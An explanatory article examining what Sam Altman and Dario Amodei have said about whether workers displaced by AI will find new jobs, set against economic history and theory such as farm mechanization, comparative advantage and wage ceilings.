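# What AI lab leaders have said about whether displaced workers will find new jobs

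## Why do many economists expect displaced workers to find new jobs?

Many economists expect displaced workers to find new jobs because new jobs followed earlier waves of machinery, but economists are divided over what the new work would pay. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, have both predicted that artificial intelligence will take over much of the work people are now paid to do. They disagree with each other, and at times with their own earlier statements, about whether the people who lose that work will find other work.

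People tend to conflate three claims: that AI can do a task, that a job disappears, and that the person who held the job finds nothing comparable. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* describes research finding that algorithms now read chest X-rays better than radiologists do, even for uncommon diseases. But reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, so a hospital that automates it may still want the radiologist. Economists call it displacement when a person loses a job because a machine now does the work. A displaced worker may find another job within a month or may never find one.

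Some economists take the risk of job losses seriously. Jason Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the thirty-five at the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. He worries that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" will make it harder to face what is coming.

### The move out of farming

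The usual precedent is American agriculture. Farming employed 72 percent of the US workforce in 1820, according to the Historical Statistics of the United States (2006). *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) puts the share at 41 percent in 1900, 21.5 percent in 1930, 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and 1.9 percent in 2000. By 2022, on-farm jobs made up 1.2 percent of US employment, according to *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment* (Kassel, 2023). This decline did not lead to permanent mass unemployment, though someone in 1900 who foresaw it might reasonably have predicted that it would.

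Farm jobs fell while farms produced far more. USDA's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States* puts total farm output in 2023 at roughly three times its 1948 level, and labor input 76 percent lower. Output per unit of labor was therefore about twelve times as high as in 1948. Tractors, chemicals, and better plant and animal breeds account for much of the gain, and farmers bought many of these from other industries.

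But people did not want twelve times as much food. Farm prices rose less than half as fast as prices in general between 1948 and 2004, according to MacDonald and Wang's *Productivity Growth Drives Expanded Agricultural*. Households spent a shrinking share of their income on food and more on other goods and services, which workers had to provide. *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910 and 2000*, from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives an idea of which occupations those workers were in.

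| Share of US employment, percent | 1910 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical workers | 4.4 | 23.3 |
| Clerical workers | 5.2 | 17.4 |
| Service workers outside private homes | 3.5 | 13.0 |
| Managers, officials and proprietors | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| Sales workers | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Craft workers and foremen | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| Operatives (mostly people who run machines) | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| Servants in private homes | 6.0 | 0.5 |
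| Laborers outside farms and mines | 10.4 | 3.7 |
| Farmers and farm laborers | 33.0 | 1.2 |

Operatives also declined over the ninety years, so factory jobs did not simply replace farm jobs. The growth came in office, professional and service jobs. Some of it was in food-related work. Kassel counts 22.1 million jobs in agriculture, food and related industries, only 2.6 million of them on farms. Some of the growth was also in new occupations. David Autor (2024), an economist at MIT, points out that oncologists, software engineers and patent lawyers did not exist until innovations created a need for them.

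The table, however, shows how a country changed over more than a working lifetime, not what happened to individual people. Farming's share of the population shrank in every decade from 1880, but the number of people living on farms grew from 22 million in 1880 to 32 million in 1910, then held steady for thirty years. The large decline came later, when more than 15 million people left the farm sector between 1945 and 1960. Olmstead and Rhode's *Farms and Farm Structure*, the source of these figures, mentions the pull of other occupations on farmers "and especially their children". Much of the adjustment came from children not taking up their parents' work.

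Adult farm workers did worse than their children when tractors arrived. Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, linked people's 1910 and 1930 census records to see how they fared where farmers adopted tractors. Farm workers who were already adults suffered large losses of employment, and many left the labor force. Most did not move away to look for other work. People who had been children on farms in the same places adapted well and tended to stay in farm work. By 1940 the harm to the older group was smaller but still visible. Eisner concludes that adjustment happens more between generations than within one person's life, which makes farming a weak example for reassuring a worker of fifty.

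The effect of farm machinery on workers also depended on the state of the economy. During the Depression of the 1930s, the cities had no jobs to offer, and many workers from mechanized farms turned to poor land where they could at least feed themselves. Boone and Wilse-Samson, in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, isolate the effect of machinery by comparing smooth farmland, which suits tractors, with rugged farmland, which doesn't. Smoother areas lost people and farm jobs relative to rugged ones, but only during the severe downturn.

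In *Refugees from Dust and Shrinking Land*, Long and Siu tracked people who left the Dust Bowl in the 1930s and found no lasting harm to their working lives. Farmers who moved ended up better off. But drought as well as economics pushed these people out, and farmers were less likely to move than people in any other occupation. Nonwhite tenants, who had little to fall back on, ran 718,000 American farms in 1920 and 86,000 in 1959. The government also paid for part of the transition through the price and income supports that have been central to US farm policy since 1933, and many families who stayed on the land took second jobs. By 2002, according to Dimitri and colleagues, 93 percent of farm households had some off-farm income.

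### Why the amount of work is not fixed

Economists use the term "lump of labor fallacy" for the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed, so that any work machines do is lost to people. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), Noah Smith, an economist who writes a widely read blog, describes a similar belief among the AI engineers and investors he knows in San Francisco. They think automation leaves people with fewer and fewer tasks, and that wages fall as displaced workers crowd into those that remain. Smith replies that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, and that the range of paid work has grown throughout centuries of automation.

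*AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (Smith, 2026) quotes an account by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of how displaced workers can find new jobs. Machines take over some tasks, which hurts labor, but they also make production cheaper, and the gains raise demand for the tasks that machines do not do. New technology also creates new tasks for people. For example, the power loom replaced master weavers but needed technicians and engineers.

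No law of economics guarantees that new tasks will appear as fast as old ones disappear. Smith notes that Acemoglu himself assumes many of the new tasks AI creates will be harmful, such as misinformation and cybercrime. Amodei raises a different objection, that AI will also have the skills any new jobs would require.

Within a single industry, employment depends a good deal on how buyers respond to a lower price. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose output per worker rises tenfold, the price falls to a tenth, and the elasticity is a constant *e*. Purchases then grow by a factor of 10^*e*. Since each worker makes ten times as much, employment is multiplied by 10^*e* ÷ 10.

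If each worker does the work of ten and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy about 3.2 times as much as before, and the industry needs 32 percent of its old workforce. At an elasticity of 1, they buy ten times as much and employment stays level. At 1.5, they buy almost 32 times as much and employment roughly triples.

The tripling is an example of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to produce raises demand so much that total use of an input, in this case labor, grows. In the 1860s, William Stanley Jevons described how more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

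Farming is near the bottom of this range. Labor input fell to 24 percent of its 1948 level as output per unit of labor rose about twelvefold, which is what the formula gives for an elasticity a little under 0.5. The match is only approximate, because farm prices did not fall to a twelfth of their earlier level, and population, incomes and exports also changed. Boone and Wilse-Samson quote two authors who in 1937 were already blaming low elasticity and fast-growing output for the long slump in agriculture. Software may be at the other end, at least for now, since developers' share of US employment has been rising while AI writes more and more of the code.

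So someone can reject the lump of labor fallacy and still expect a particular industry to lose two thirds of its workers. Those workers will then need jobs in other industries, and their chances of finding them will depend a good deal on whether AI is already doing that work.

### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on wages

The farming precedent offers little guidance on an AI that is better than people at every task. Economists approach that case with comparative advantage, the principle that a party worse at everything can still gain by specializing in the tasks where its disadvantage is smallest. David Ricardo developed the principle in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries.

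Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 1,000 reports or 100 consultations, while a person can produce either one report or one consultation in an hour. The AI is far more productive at both. But for each consultation, the AI gives up ten reports, while the person gives up only one. The opportunity cost of doing something is what a producer gives up to do it, and the person's is lower for consultations. It therefore makes sense to leave consultations to the person, who can trade each one for up to ten reports instead of spending the hour writing one.

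This reasoning is correct, and it still holds if the AI improves by the same proportion at every task. But popular versions of it often leave out a limit on what the person can charge. A client who finds the person too expensive can rent computing instead, and a consultation that takes the person an hour takes only a hundredth of an hour of computing. If computing rents for $2,000 an hour, the consultation costs $20 that way, so the person cannot charge more than $20 an hour. If the rent falls to $20 an hour, the most the person can charge falls to 20 cents.

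In both cases the person has the same comparative advantage and can earn the equivalent of ten reports an hour. That is $20 an hour if a report costs $2, but only 20 cents if it costs two cents. The lower wage could buy less food and housing, whose prices depend on land and energy and may not fall along with the price of computing.

Comparative advantage by itself therefore supports only the claim that there will be jobs, not the claim that they will pay well. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss*, a LessWrong essay, similarly objects that people use a correct statement about production to predict welfare. Its open questions include how many jobs there will be, what they will pay, and who will own the systems that produce the surplus.

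### Smith, Susskind and Restrepo on what the work would pay

Smith is the best-known defender of the view that displaced workers will find new jobs, and his argument depends on computing staying expensive. In one of his examples, a unit of computing could produce $1,000 of value by doing an hour of medical work, while a human doctor would produce $200. The same computing could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so its owner would use it for that and the human doctor would keep the work. Smith adds that patients might pay the doctor well if AI has made society very rich.

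Readers objected that computing will become as cheap as microchips have. Smith answers that they are confusing the cost of producing computing power with its opportunity cost, which is what it could earn elsewhere. He argues that as AI becomes more abundant, society gets richer and spends more on AI's best uses, which raises the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else.

That is the weakest step in the argument. Firms can run many copies of an AI system. As they add copies to the most lucrative use, the return on each additional copy ordinarily falls until it is worth using the next one in the clinic instead. Greater wealth may raise the return again, but comparative advantage doesn't determine which effect is larger.

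Smith has since narrowed the claim. Introducing his 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he says he only ever meant that well-paid work for everyone is possible, and that it follows if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of computing power would do that, as would legal limits on the land and energy that data centers may use. He now reads his essay as a case for such legal limits.

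The worry is that people could lose out to AI as horses did to motor vehicles. Horses had a comparative advantage too, in pulling things, but the city land and human care they needed became more valuable in other uses. People and AI both need energy. If energy were the only limit on computing, the owners of AI could bid its price beyond what ordinary people can pay. Smith doubts this will happen, because governments would probably step in and because chip production has limits other than energy, such as the cost of a chip factory, which has tended to double every four years.

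Even so, he expects the adjustment to be painful. Humans might stop working as doctors for ten years and then return to the job, by which time medical schools would have declined.

The economist Daniel Susskind also concludes that some work would remain for people even if machines outdid them at everything. He gives three reasons, which he calls limits. "General equilibrium limits" is his term for comparative advantage. Preference limits arise because customers care how something is done as well as what they get. People still want to watch humans play chess, though computers have been beating world champions since 1997, and a dying patient may want the company of someone who can feel what is happening and not merely recognize it. Moral limits apply where people believe a human ought to decide, as in sentencing a defendant or firing a weapon.

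Susskind does not consider comparative advantage, a taste for human work or moral limits a secure source of jobs. In some of his models, workers keep their comparative advantage in a shrinking set of tasks while their wages fall to zero. People who prefer human work may change their minds once machines' results are good enough, and few patients would insist on a human diagnosis no matter how much it harmed their health. Moral limits hold firm only for people whose convictions give no weight to results.

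Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, works out the wage ceiling for a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). His model assumes that the supply of computing grows without bound and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with computing. He gives little weight to people's preference for human workers. Restrepo argues that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch, so tasks that need that touch just take more computing to automate.

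Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and delivering goods are his likely examples. Other work is supplementary, in that growth can continue while the amount stays fixed, and here he lists hospitality, crafts and, perhaps, academic economics. In the long run computing takes over all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some alongside it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. If all work is a bottleneck, total output settles down to

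*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + the sum over all skills of *c* × *H*)

where *Q* is the stock of computing, *A* is the output that one more unit of computing yields, *H* is the number of people with a given skill, and *c* is the computing it would take to replace one of them at the most demanding task they can do. People have become an addition to the stock of computing. Each earns *A* × *c*, the value of the computing they save, just as the consultant above earned the price of a hundredth of an hour. Those in supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than that, because otherwise somebody would have automated it.

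Restrepo argues that AI would not leave part of the essential work to people, as Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage might suggest, because the human part would stay the same size while the rest grew, and would soon hold everything back. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle, which doesn't require both sides to specialize fully. When one trading partner is very large, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. In the example, this means that the AI also gives consultations and the person earns exactly the ceiling.

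Restrepo also disagrees with Smith about the value of computing. In his basic model, *A* settles at a constant, so wages stop rising while output keeps growing with *Q*. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land, falls to zero. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain. For all the world's computers, he gives a figure of about 10²¹ today, equal to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, and possibly 10⁵⁴ in the far future. On these very rough numbers, the world is a long way from the end state he describes. When he extends the model so that AI also does science, the equations imply that wages rise with technology, though still more slowly than output.

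Wages can stay above zero even if labor's share of income falls to zero. Restrepo proves that if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to, and be better off. If land or energy is also scarce, people in the zone must compete with the AI economy for it, and the guarantee no longer holds. This is the same problem as with Smith's horses. Restrepo thinks it is limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and land.

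The guarantee applies to workers as a whole, not to each worker. If scarce computing limits the pace of automation, the change is gradual, and workers move step by step to the tasks that would take the most computing to automate. If computing is plentiful and each advance in software is used immediately, pay changes in jumps. Workers whose tasks can't yet be automated can earn a large premium for a while. Once software can do the last of those tasks, these workers have none left to move to, and their pay immediately falls to the cost of the computing that can replace them.

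## What has Sam Altman said, and how has his view changed?

Altman has said since 2021 that people will find new things to do after AI takes over much of their current work. He has changed his mind about how soon office jobs will disappear, and he has become less definite about what governments should do for people whose labor loses its value.

### The argument of 2021

In March 2021, twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman (2021) published the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He reached a conclusion about wages much like Restrepo's, though he didn't use equations.

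He expected thinking software to do more and more of the work people do. Within five years it would read legal documents and give medical advice, which AI now does. Within the next decade it would do assembly-line work, and in the decades after that almost everything. The price of many kinds of labor would "fall toward zero". Since labor is the main cost at many stages of production, goods and services would become cheaper.

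One of his examples is a house that robots build with solar power and materials from the site. It would cost little more than renting the robots, and the rent would be low because other robots had made them. The essay's title refers to Moore's law, the decades-long pattern of chips doubling in power for the same price about every two years. If housing, food and education halved in price every two years, they would cost about 3 percent of their original price after ten years.

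Lower prices don't necessarily make up for lower wages. Someone whose pay falls by 90 percent while prices fall by half can buy only a fifth of what they used to. Altman's example of a cheap house was also one built on "land you already own", and he expected land to gain value because its supply is fixed. He concluded that power would move from labor to capital and that most people would "end up worse off than they are today" unless policy changed.

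Yet in the same essay Altman wrote, "We will discover new jobs". He thought many of the remaining jobs would create little economic value in the usual sense, and that people would have more time for their families, nature and helping others. He was fairly sure people would find something to do, but he didn't expect them to make a living from it.

### The American Equity Fund

Altman therefore proposed to give everyone an income from ownership. His American Equity Fund would collect 2.5 percent of the value of large companies each year, in shares, and 2.5 percent of the value of privately held land, in cash. It would then make a yearly payment in shares and cash to every citizen over 18. This is close to a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Displaced workers would receive it even if they never found another job.

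Altman started from $50 trillion worth of US companies and $30 trillion worth of land. He assumed that both would double in ten years, and then subtracted 15 percent for the fall in prices that the tax itself would cause. With 250 million adults, the yearly payment comes to

2.5% × ($160 trillion × 0.85) ÷ 250 million = $13,600

which he gave as about $13,500. On his assumptions, roughly $8,500 of that would be in shares and $5,100 in cash.

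The multiplication is right, but two of the inputs seem to make the payment too large. The $50 trillion covers all US companies, while the tax would apply only to those above a certain size. And an annual tax would probably lower prices by more than 15 percent. Suppose a piece of land earns $5 a year and sells for $100, a 5 percent return. After the tax, a buyer who still wants 5 percent will pay only about $67, because the tax takes $1.67 of the $5 and leaves $3.33. If companies and land both lost a third of their value, the payment would be about $10,700. Prices would fall less if investors had nowhere better to put their money. Rapid growth from AI could also make up the difference, since Altman assumed only that companies would grow as fast as they had over the past century.

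Altman acknowledged that companies might move abroad or stay private to avoid the tax, but he was more concerned that they would pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it. He also acknowledged that assessors might find it too hard to value land separately from the buildings on it. He wanted the full rate to apply only once the economy had grown by 50 percent, which had most recently taken thirteen years, so anyone who lost a job early on would get much less than $13,500.

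Two tax specialists at the Tax Foundation, a policy research group, have objected to this general kind of plan. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) don't discuss the fund, but they oppose rewriting the tax code based on a speculative forecast of job losses. They want low rates, broad bases and no penalties for investment, and they note that investors already owe tax on their gains when they sell shares. A yearly tax on companies' market value is hard to reconcile with those principles. The land tax is easier to defend, because taxing land can't reduce the amount of it.

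Bunn and Muresiano also observe that workers' share of national income stayed roughly stable through a century of labor-saving machinery. That is a good reason not to assume the share will collapse, but it is little help in deciding what to do if it does, which was the case Altman had in mind. Their other example is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lose work to foreign trade. Few eligible workers use it, partly because it is hard to show that trade caused a particular layoff. The American Equity Fund would avoid this problem because nobody would have to prove why they were out of work.

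Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, makes a different criticism in *On AI* (2026). He argues that universal payments were a way to accept permanently higher unemployment, and that the newer proposals for an "AI dividend" repeat the mistake. He thinks full employment should be the goal. Altman's fund would replace some of displaced workers' pay but would not help them find comparable work.

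### From "full stop" to "nobody knows"

In 2023 Altman told Ross Andersen of *The Atlantic* that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop." He was more relaxed a year later in his essay *The Intelligence Age*. In a passage quoted in Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, he expected significant change in labor markets, both good and bad. But he thought most jobs would change more slowly than most people expected, and he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do."

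Altman added that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter, calls this a particularly bad example because people were already romanticizing the lamplighter's job before electric light replaced it. The example also leaves out what happened to the lamplighters. Society can be much richer a century later even if the people who lost their jobs never recovered, as happened with adult farm workers displaced by tractors.

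Altman said "We always find new jobs" in an interview that Fortune (2025) reported in January. The next month, in *Three Observations*, he wrote that people would find "new ways to be useful to each other", though these might not look much like today's jobs. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, the most a person could be paid for work that AI can also do would fall from $20 an hour to two cents in three years.

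Altman wrote that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up", and that governments might have to intervene early. One idea was a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. But a displaced worker could only pay rent with that budget by selling it or using it to make something that other people would buy.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, Altman predicted "whole classes of jobs going away". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please, quotes him as saying that the world would be getting richer so quickly that it could consider policies it never could before. He thought the way jobs changed after the industrial revolution was a good guide to what would happen. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that earlier tools made people more capable, but an AI that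 is better at everything "does the new job too". Mowshowitz made an exception for things that don't count unless a human does them.

Altman also said in 2025 that entire categories of jobs would be "totally, totally gone". He seems to have been thinking mainly of customer service by phone or computer. *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen* (Schneid, 2026) quotes this remark alongside his later ones.

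Altman's best-known remark came in an October 2025 interview with Rowan Cheung. Shein (2025), in *Sam Altman*, reports that Altman imagined telling a farmer fifty years ago that the internet would create a billion new jobs. The farmer wouldn't have believed him, Altman said, and would probably have thought of what he and Cheung do, "That's not real work." Altman said farming is real work because it keeps people alive, and that people today might think equally little of future jobs.

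The remark offended many people, partly because headlines presented the farmer's opinion as Altman's own. Futurism's *Altman Reality* grants that he had a point about jobs changing, but ridicules the idea that this should comfort anyone about to lose one. People in the past failed to foresee most new occupations, so being unable to think of new jobs is no reason to conclude that there won't be any. But this is no evidence that there will be enough of them. Altman said he was "so willing to bet on human drives being what they are". Those drives may well keep people busy, but a job also needs somebody willing to pay for it.

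By early 2026, Altman was describing the transition more pessimistically. At a summit in India in February, he accused some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. According to Fortune, he expected new kinds of jobs to appear, but also expected the effect of AI doing existing jobs to "begin to be palpable" in the next few years.

A month later Altman spoke at an infrastructure conference held by the investment company BlackRock. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* that he said capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labor and capital, and that this changes if people in many jobs find it hard "to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. He predicted a "painful adjustment" over the next few years. "I don't think anyone knows what to do," he said, though five years earlier he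 had proposed tax rates and a payment per adult.

OpenAI was surer than Altman of how to respond. Earlier in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*, the company published a 13-page paper that called for taxes on automated labor, trials of a 32-hour working week and a national wealth fund partly financed by AI companies. The wealth fund resembles the American Equity Fund.

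### "Delighted to be wrong"

Altman's tone changed in the spring. Around the start of May he posted on X that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not build "entities to replace them". Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* also quotes him as calling "jobs doomerism" "likely long-term wrong".

On May 26 he spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026). He said that OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology when they launched ChatGPT in 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong about this". He no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse", but he defended his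 earlier warnings because he had seen a real risk, and added that "it still may" happen.

His explanation was that people care about dealing with other people. He learned how much they care when he let an AI answer his email and his messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, with a note that it was "Sam's AI". He went back to answering some of the messages himself, and he now thought that many jobs had a human part that AI would not replace.

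This is weak evidence about office jobs. People who write to the head of OpenAI presumably want to reach Altman in particular, but few customers care which employee reconciles an account or drafts a contract, and they may never meet that person. Much entry-level white-collar work is like this, so a preference for human contact can't be the main reason it has survived. Slow adoption, which Altman himself had predicted in *The Intelligence Age*, would explain it better.

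The argument is stronger for work in which human contact is much of what the customer pays for. The economist Alex Imas expects lasting jobs in what he calls the relational sector, which includes nurses, therapists, teachers and live performers. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) also lists customers' wish for human interaction among the reasons a job may survive even though AI can do many of its tasks. Smith, who discusses Imas in Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, is skeptical. He has seen people pay more for a driverless Waymo taxi to avoid dealing with a human driver, and he suspects that children who grow up with AI tutors and companions will care less about human contact. Even if Imas is right, a displaced accountant would have to retrain as a nurse or a teacher, and might earn less.

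### What he has said since

In June, Altman told CNBC that the companies he knew that had adopted AI the most were hiring the most. Outlook Business's *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More* adds his claim that companies which blame AI for layoffs tend to use it least. Both claims could be true even if AI creates no jobs overall. A fast-growing company can afford more software and more staff, and it may be taking customers from competitors that are cutting staff.

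He went further in July, writing that he was "pretty sure" AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed so far. "This is not what I expected," he added. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating* counters that no study had yet found a significant effect of AI on the overall labor market. The lack of a measured effect counts against both his new claim and his earlier fears.

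Later that month he said on a podcast that he didn't expect AI to shorten the working week. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*, quotes him as predicting that people will be "much busier than we thought" and secretly happy about it. This is an odd prediction from the head of a company that had just proposed trials of a 32-hour week. It also differs from his post in May, where he wrote that people who didn't want to work hard would not have to.

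By October he was again stressing how much work AI would take over. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*, reports an interview at Stanford's business school in which Altman said AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today. He thought this would take longer than many people expect, and advised the students to start companies. He said people with drive, ideas and new skills tend to do relatively well "when the ground is shaking the ...". That may be good advice for Stanford MBA students, but it is less useful to a fifty-year-old who has just lost a job in customer service.

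### Evidence or salesmanship?

Other technology executives sounded more hopeful in mid-2026. 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the share of chief executives who expected investment in AI to lead to large job cuts fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026, according to surveys by the consultants EY-Parthenon. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said there should in theory be more jobs in future if companies raise people's productivity faster than they automate. Meta had begun laying off 8,000 people in May.

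According to 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, instead says work will become optional, more like a hobby, which is hopeful only if people have some other income. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *Fortune* early in the year that AI would bring a "kind of new renaissance" after a shakeout of about ten years, Lichtenberg reports.

Many others did not share this optimism. In the week of Altman's Sydney interview, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) says the two companies' "hype and doom" make it nearly impossible for anyone else to know what is coming. In July more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a warning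 about AI and jobs. The signers included OpenAI executives, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

Altman says he changed his mind because the job losses he expected had not arrived. MIT economist David Autor thinks executives may indeed have noticed that the labor market was not collapsing. He also suggests, in the article that 凤凰网科技 summarizes, that they may have realized it is bad business to tell people their new product will destroy the economy.

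OpenAI had particular reasons to be reassuring. At the time of the Sydney interview, it was preparing to file confidentially for an initial public offering. Reuters had reported that it might seek a valuation of $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion. Smith adds that polls had turned sharply against AI and that politicians were beginning to discuss nationalizing the leading companies. He also says Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and Altman may have seen a business opportunity in promising to help workers rather than replace them.

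Commercial interest is a plausible motive, but it is hard to test because it could explain the earlier warnings just as well. As Smith points out, talk of replacing people appealed to investors and corporate customers who hoped to stop paying for labor. Altman gave no employment figures in Sydney, which makes it harder to believe that data alone persuaded him. But if he had only wanted to calm the public, he probably would not have told an audience in October that AI would take over large parts of their jobs. Smith also thinks the new message could do some good even if it began as public relations, because researchers who keep describing AI as a tool for people may start trying to build it that way.

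## What has Dario Amodei said, and why does he doubt the historical pattern?

Amodei thinks AI will make most workers more productive at first, and will later be able to do nearly everything they could be paid for. He has held both views since at least 2024 but stresses one or the other depending on the occasion, so he seems to have changed his mind more than he has.

### From "Machines of Loving Grace" to the 2025 warning

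Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good AI could do, but it ends by discussing work. He argued that as long as AI is better at only 90 percent of a job, the person who does the other 10 percent becomes far more productive. Their pay rises, he wrote, and the 10 percent expands until it employs almost everyone.

Suppose AI does a share *s* of a job and its part takes no time. A worker can then produce 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as much as before, which is ten times at 90 percent and a hundred times at 99 percent. But at 90 percent, the remaining work keeps everyone fully employed only if buyers want ten times as much, which requires an elasticity of 1 in the earlier demand calculation. At an elasticity of 0.5, about two thirds of the workers have to look for jobs in other industries. When AI does 100 percent of the job, the worker has nothing left to do, so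 a job can seem to be improving until shortly before it disappears.

Amodei thought comparative advantage would protect people for a while even then, if AI stayed expensive for some tasks or if people and AI needed different resources. In the long run, he expected AI to become "so broadly effective and so cheap" that comparative advantage would no longer protect them, and society would have to rethink how the economy works. He suspected that universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. He also said people might stay economically valuable in some way that the usual models don't predict.

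Amodei made his best-known forecast in May 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years.

Amodei's forecast covers half of entry-level office jobs, not half of all jobs, and he said only that this could happen. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. An unemployment rate doesn't show how long each person stays out of work. A rate of 15 percent could mean that many people are out of work for a few months each, or that fewer people are out of work for years.

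Amodei raised the second possibility with Axios. He said it could become hard for much of the population "to really contribute", which would weaken democracy because ordinary people would lose their economic leverage. But he gave no date or number for that.

The warning mostly fits the 2024 essay. Amodei uses "short term" to mean the period before AI can do whole jobs, however many years that lasts. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, he said powerful AI, his term for AI that outperforms leading experts in most fields, could come "as early as 2026". The short term could therefore end within the warning's five years, and it would probably end first for junior staff, whose work is easier to hand over completely. Still, an economy that employs "almost everyone" is hard to reconcile with one in five people being out of work. In 2024 he said little about how rough the transition might be.

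Amodei also suggested to Axios a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. Axios writes that this could raise trillions of dollars. At that rate, raising even $1 trillion a year would require about $33 trillion in annual revenue, more than the US economy produced in 2025.

### Four ways AI may differ from farm machinery

Some critics accused Amodei of the lump of labor fallacy, the assumption that the amount of work is fixed. He answered them in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* by describing how farming was mechanized. Better plows first made farmers more productive. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over parts of the job, and farmers did more of what was left. Once tractors and combine harvesters did nearly everything, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei agrees that the amount of work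 is not fixed, but he "would bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course.

Amodei's account of the history leaves out the adult farm workers who lost their livelihoods to tractors. Some of what he fears from AI has therefore already happened to one generation of workers.

The first difference Amodei mentions is speed. In two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. He concedes that speed alone would not stop employment from eventually recovering, but would make the transition unusually painful. But if labor markets adjust mainly because children choose different work from their parents, a ten-year change is too fast for that adjustment, and employment could recover without the people who lost their jobs ever finding new ones.

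Amodei bases his claim about lasting job loss on what he calls AI's cognitive breadth. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities. If a machine could do only one of these jobs, graduates could switch to the others, but AI may disrupt all three at once. He expects AI to be good at the new jobs that would normally appear, too. He therefore calls it a "general labor substitute", whereas earlier machines replaced people only in particular jobs. If he is right, the new tasks Acemoglu and Restrepo describe will create demand for computing rather than for workers.

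The breadth of AI's abilities is Amodei's best argument, but it depends on AI matching people at almost all work. A few lasting gaps could employ many people if they are in work the economy needs in large amounts. In Restrepo's model, people can still work even when AI can do every useful job, but they earn no more than the cost of the computing that could replace them. Breadth is therefore a better reason to expect that displaced workers won't find comparable jobs than to expect that they won't find any.

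Amodei also thinks AI is progressing from lower to higher levels of ability. Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at coding, and he sees the same progression starting in other office work. People can retrain if a machine takes over their profession, but they can't easily become more intelligent, so he fears that those with lower intellectual ability could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

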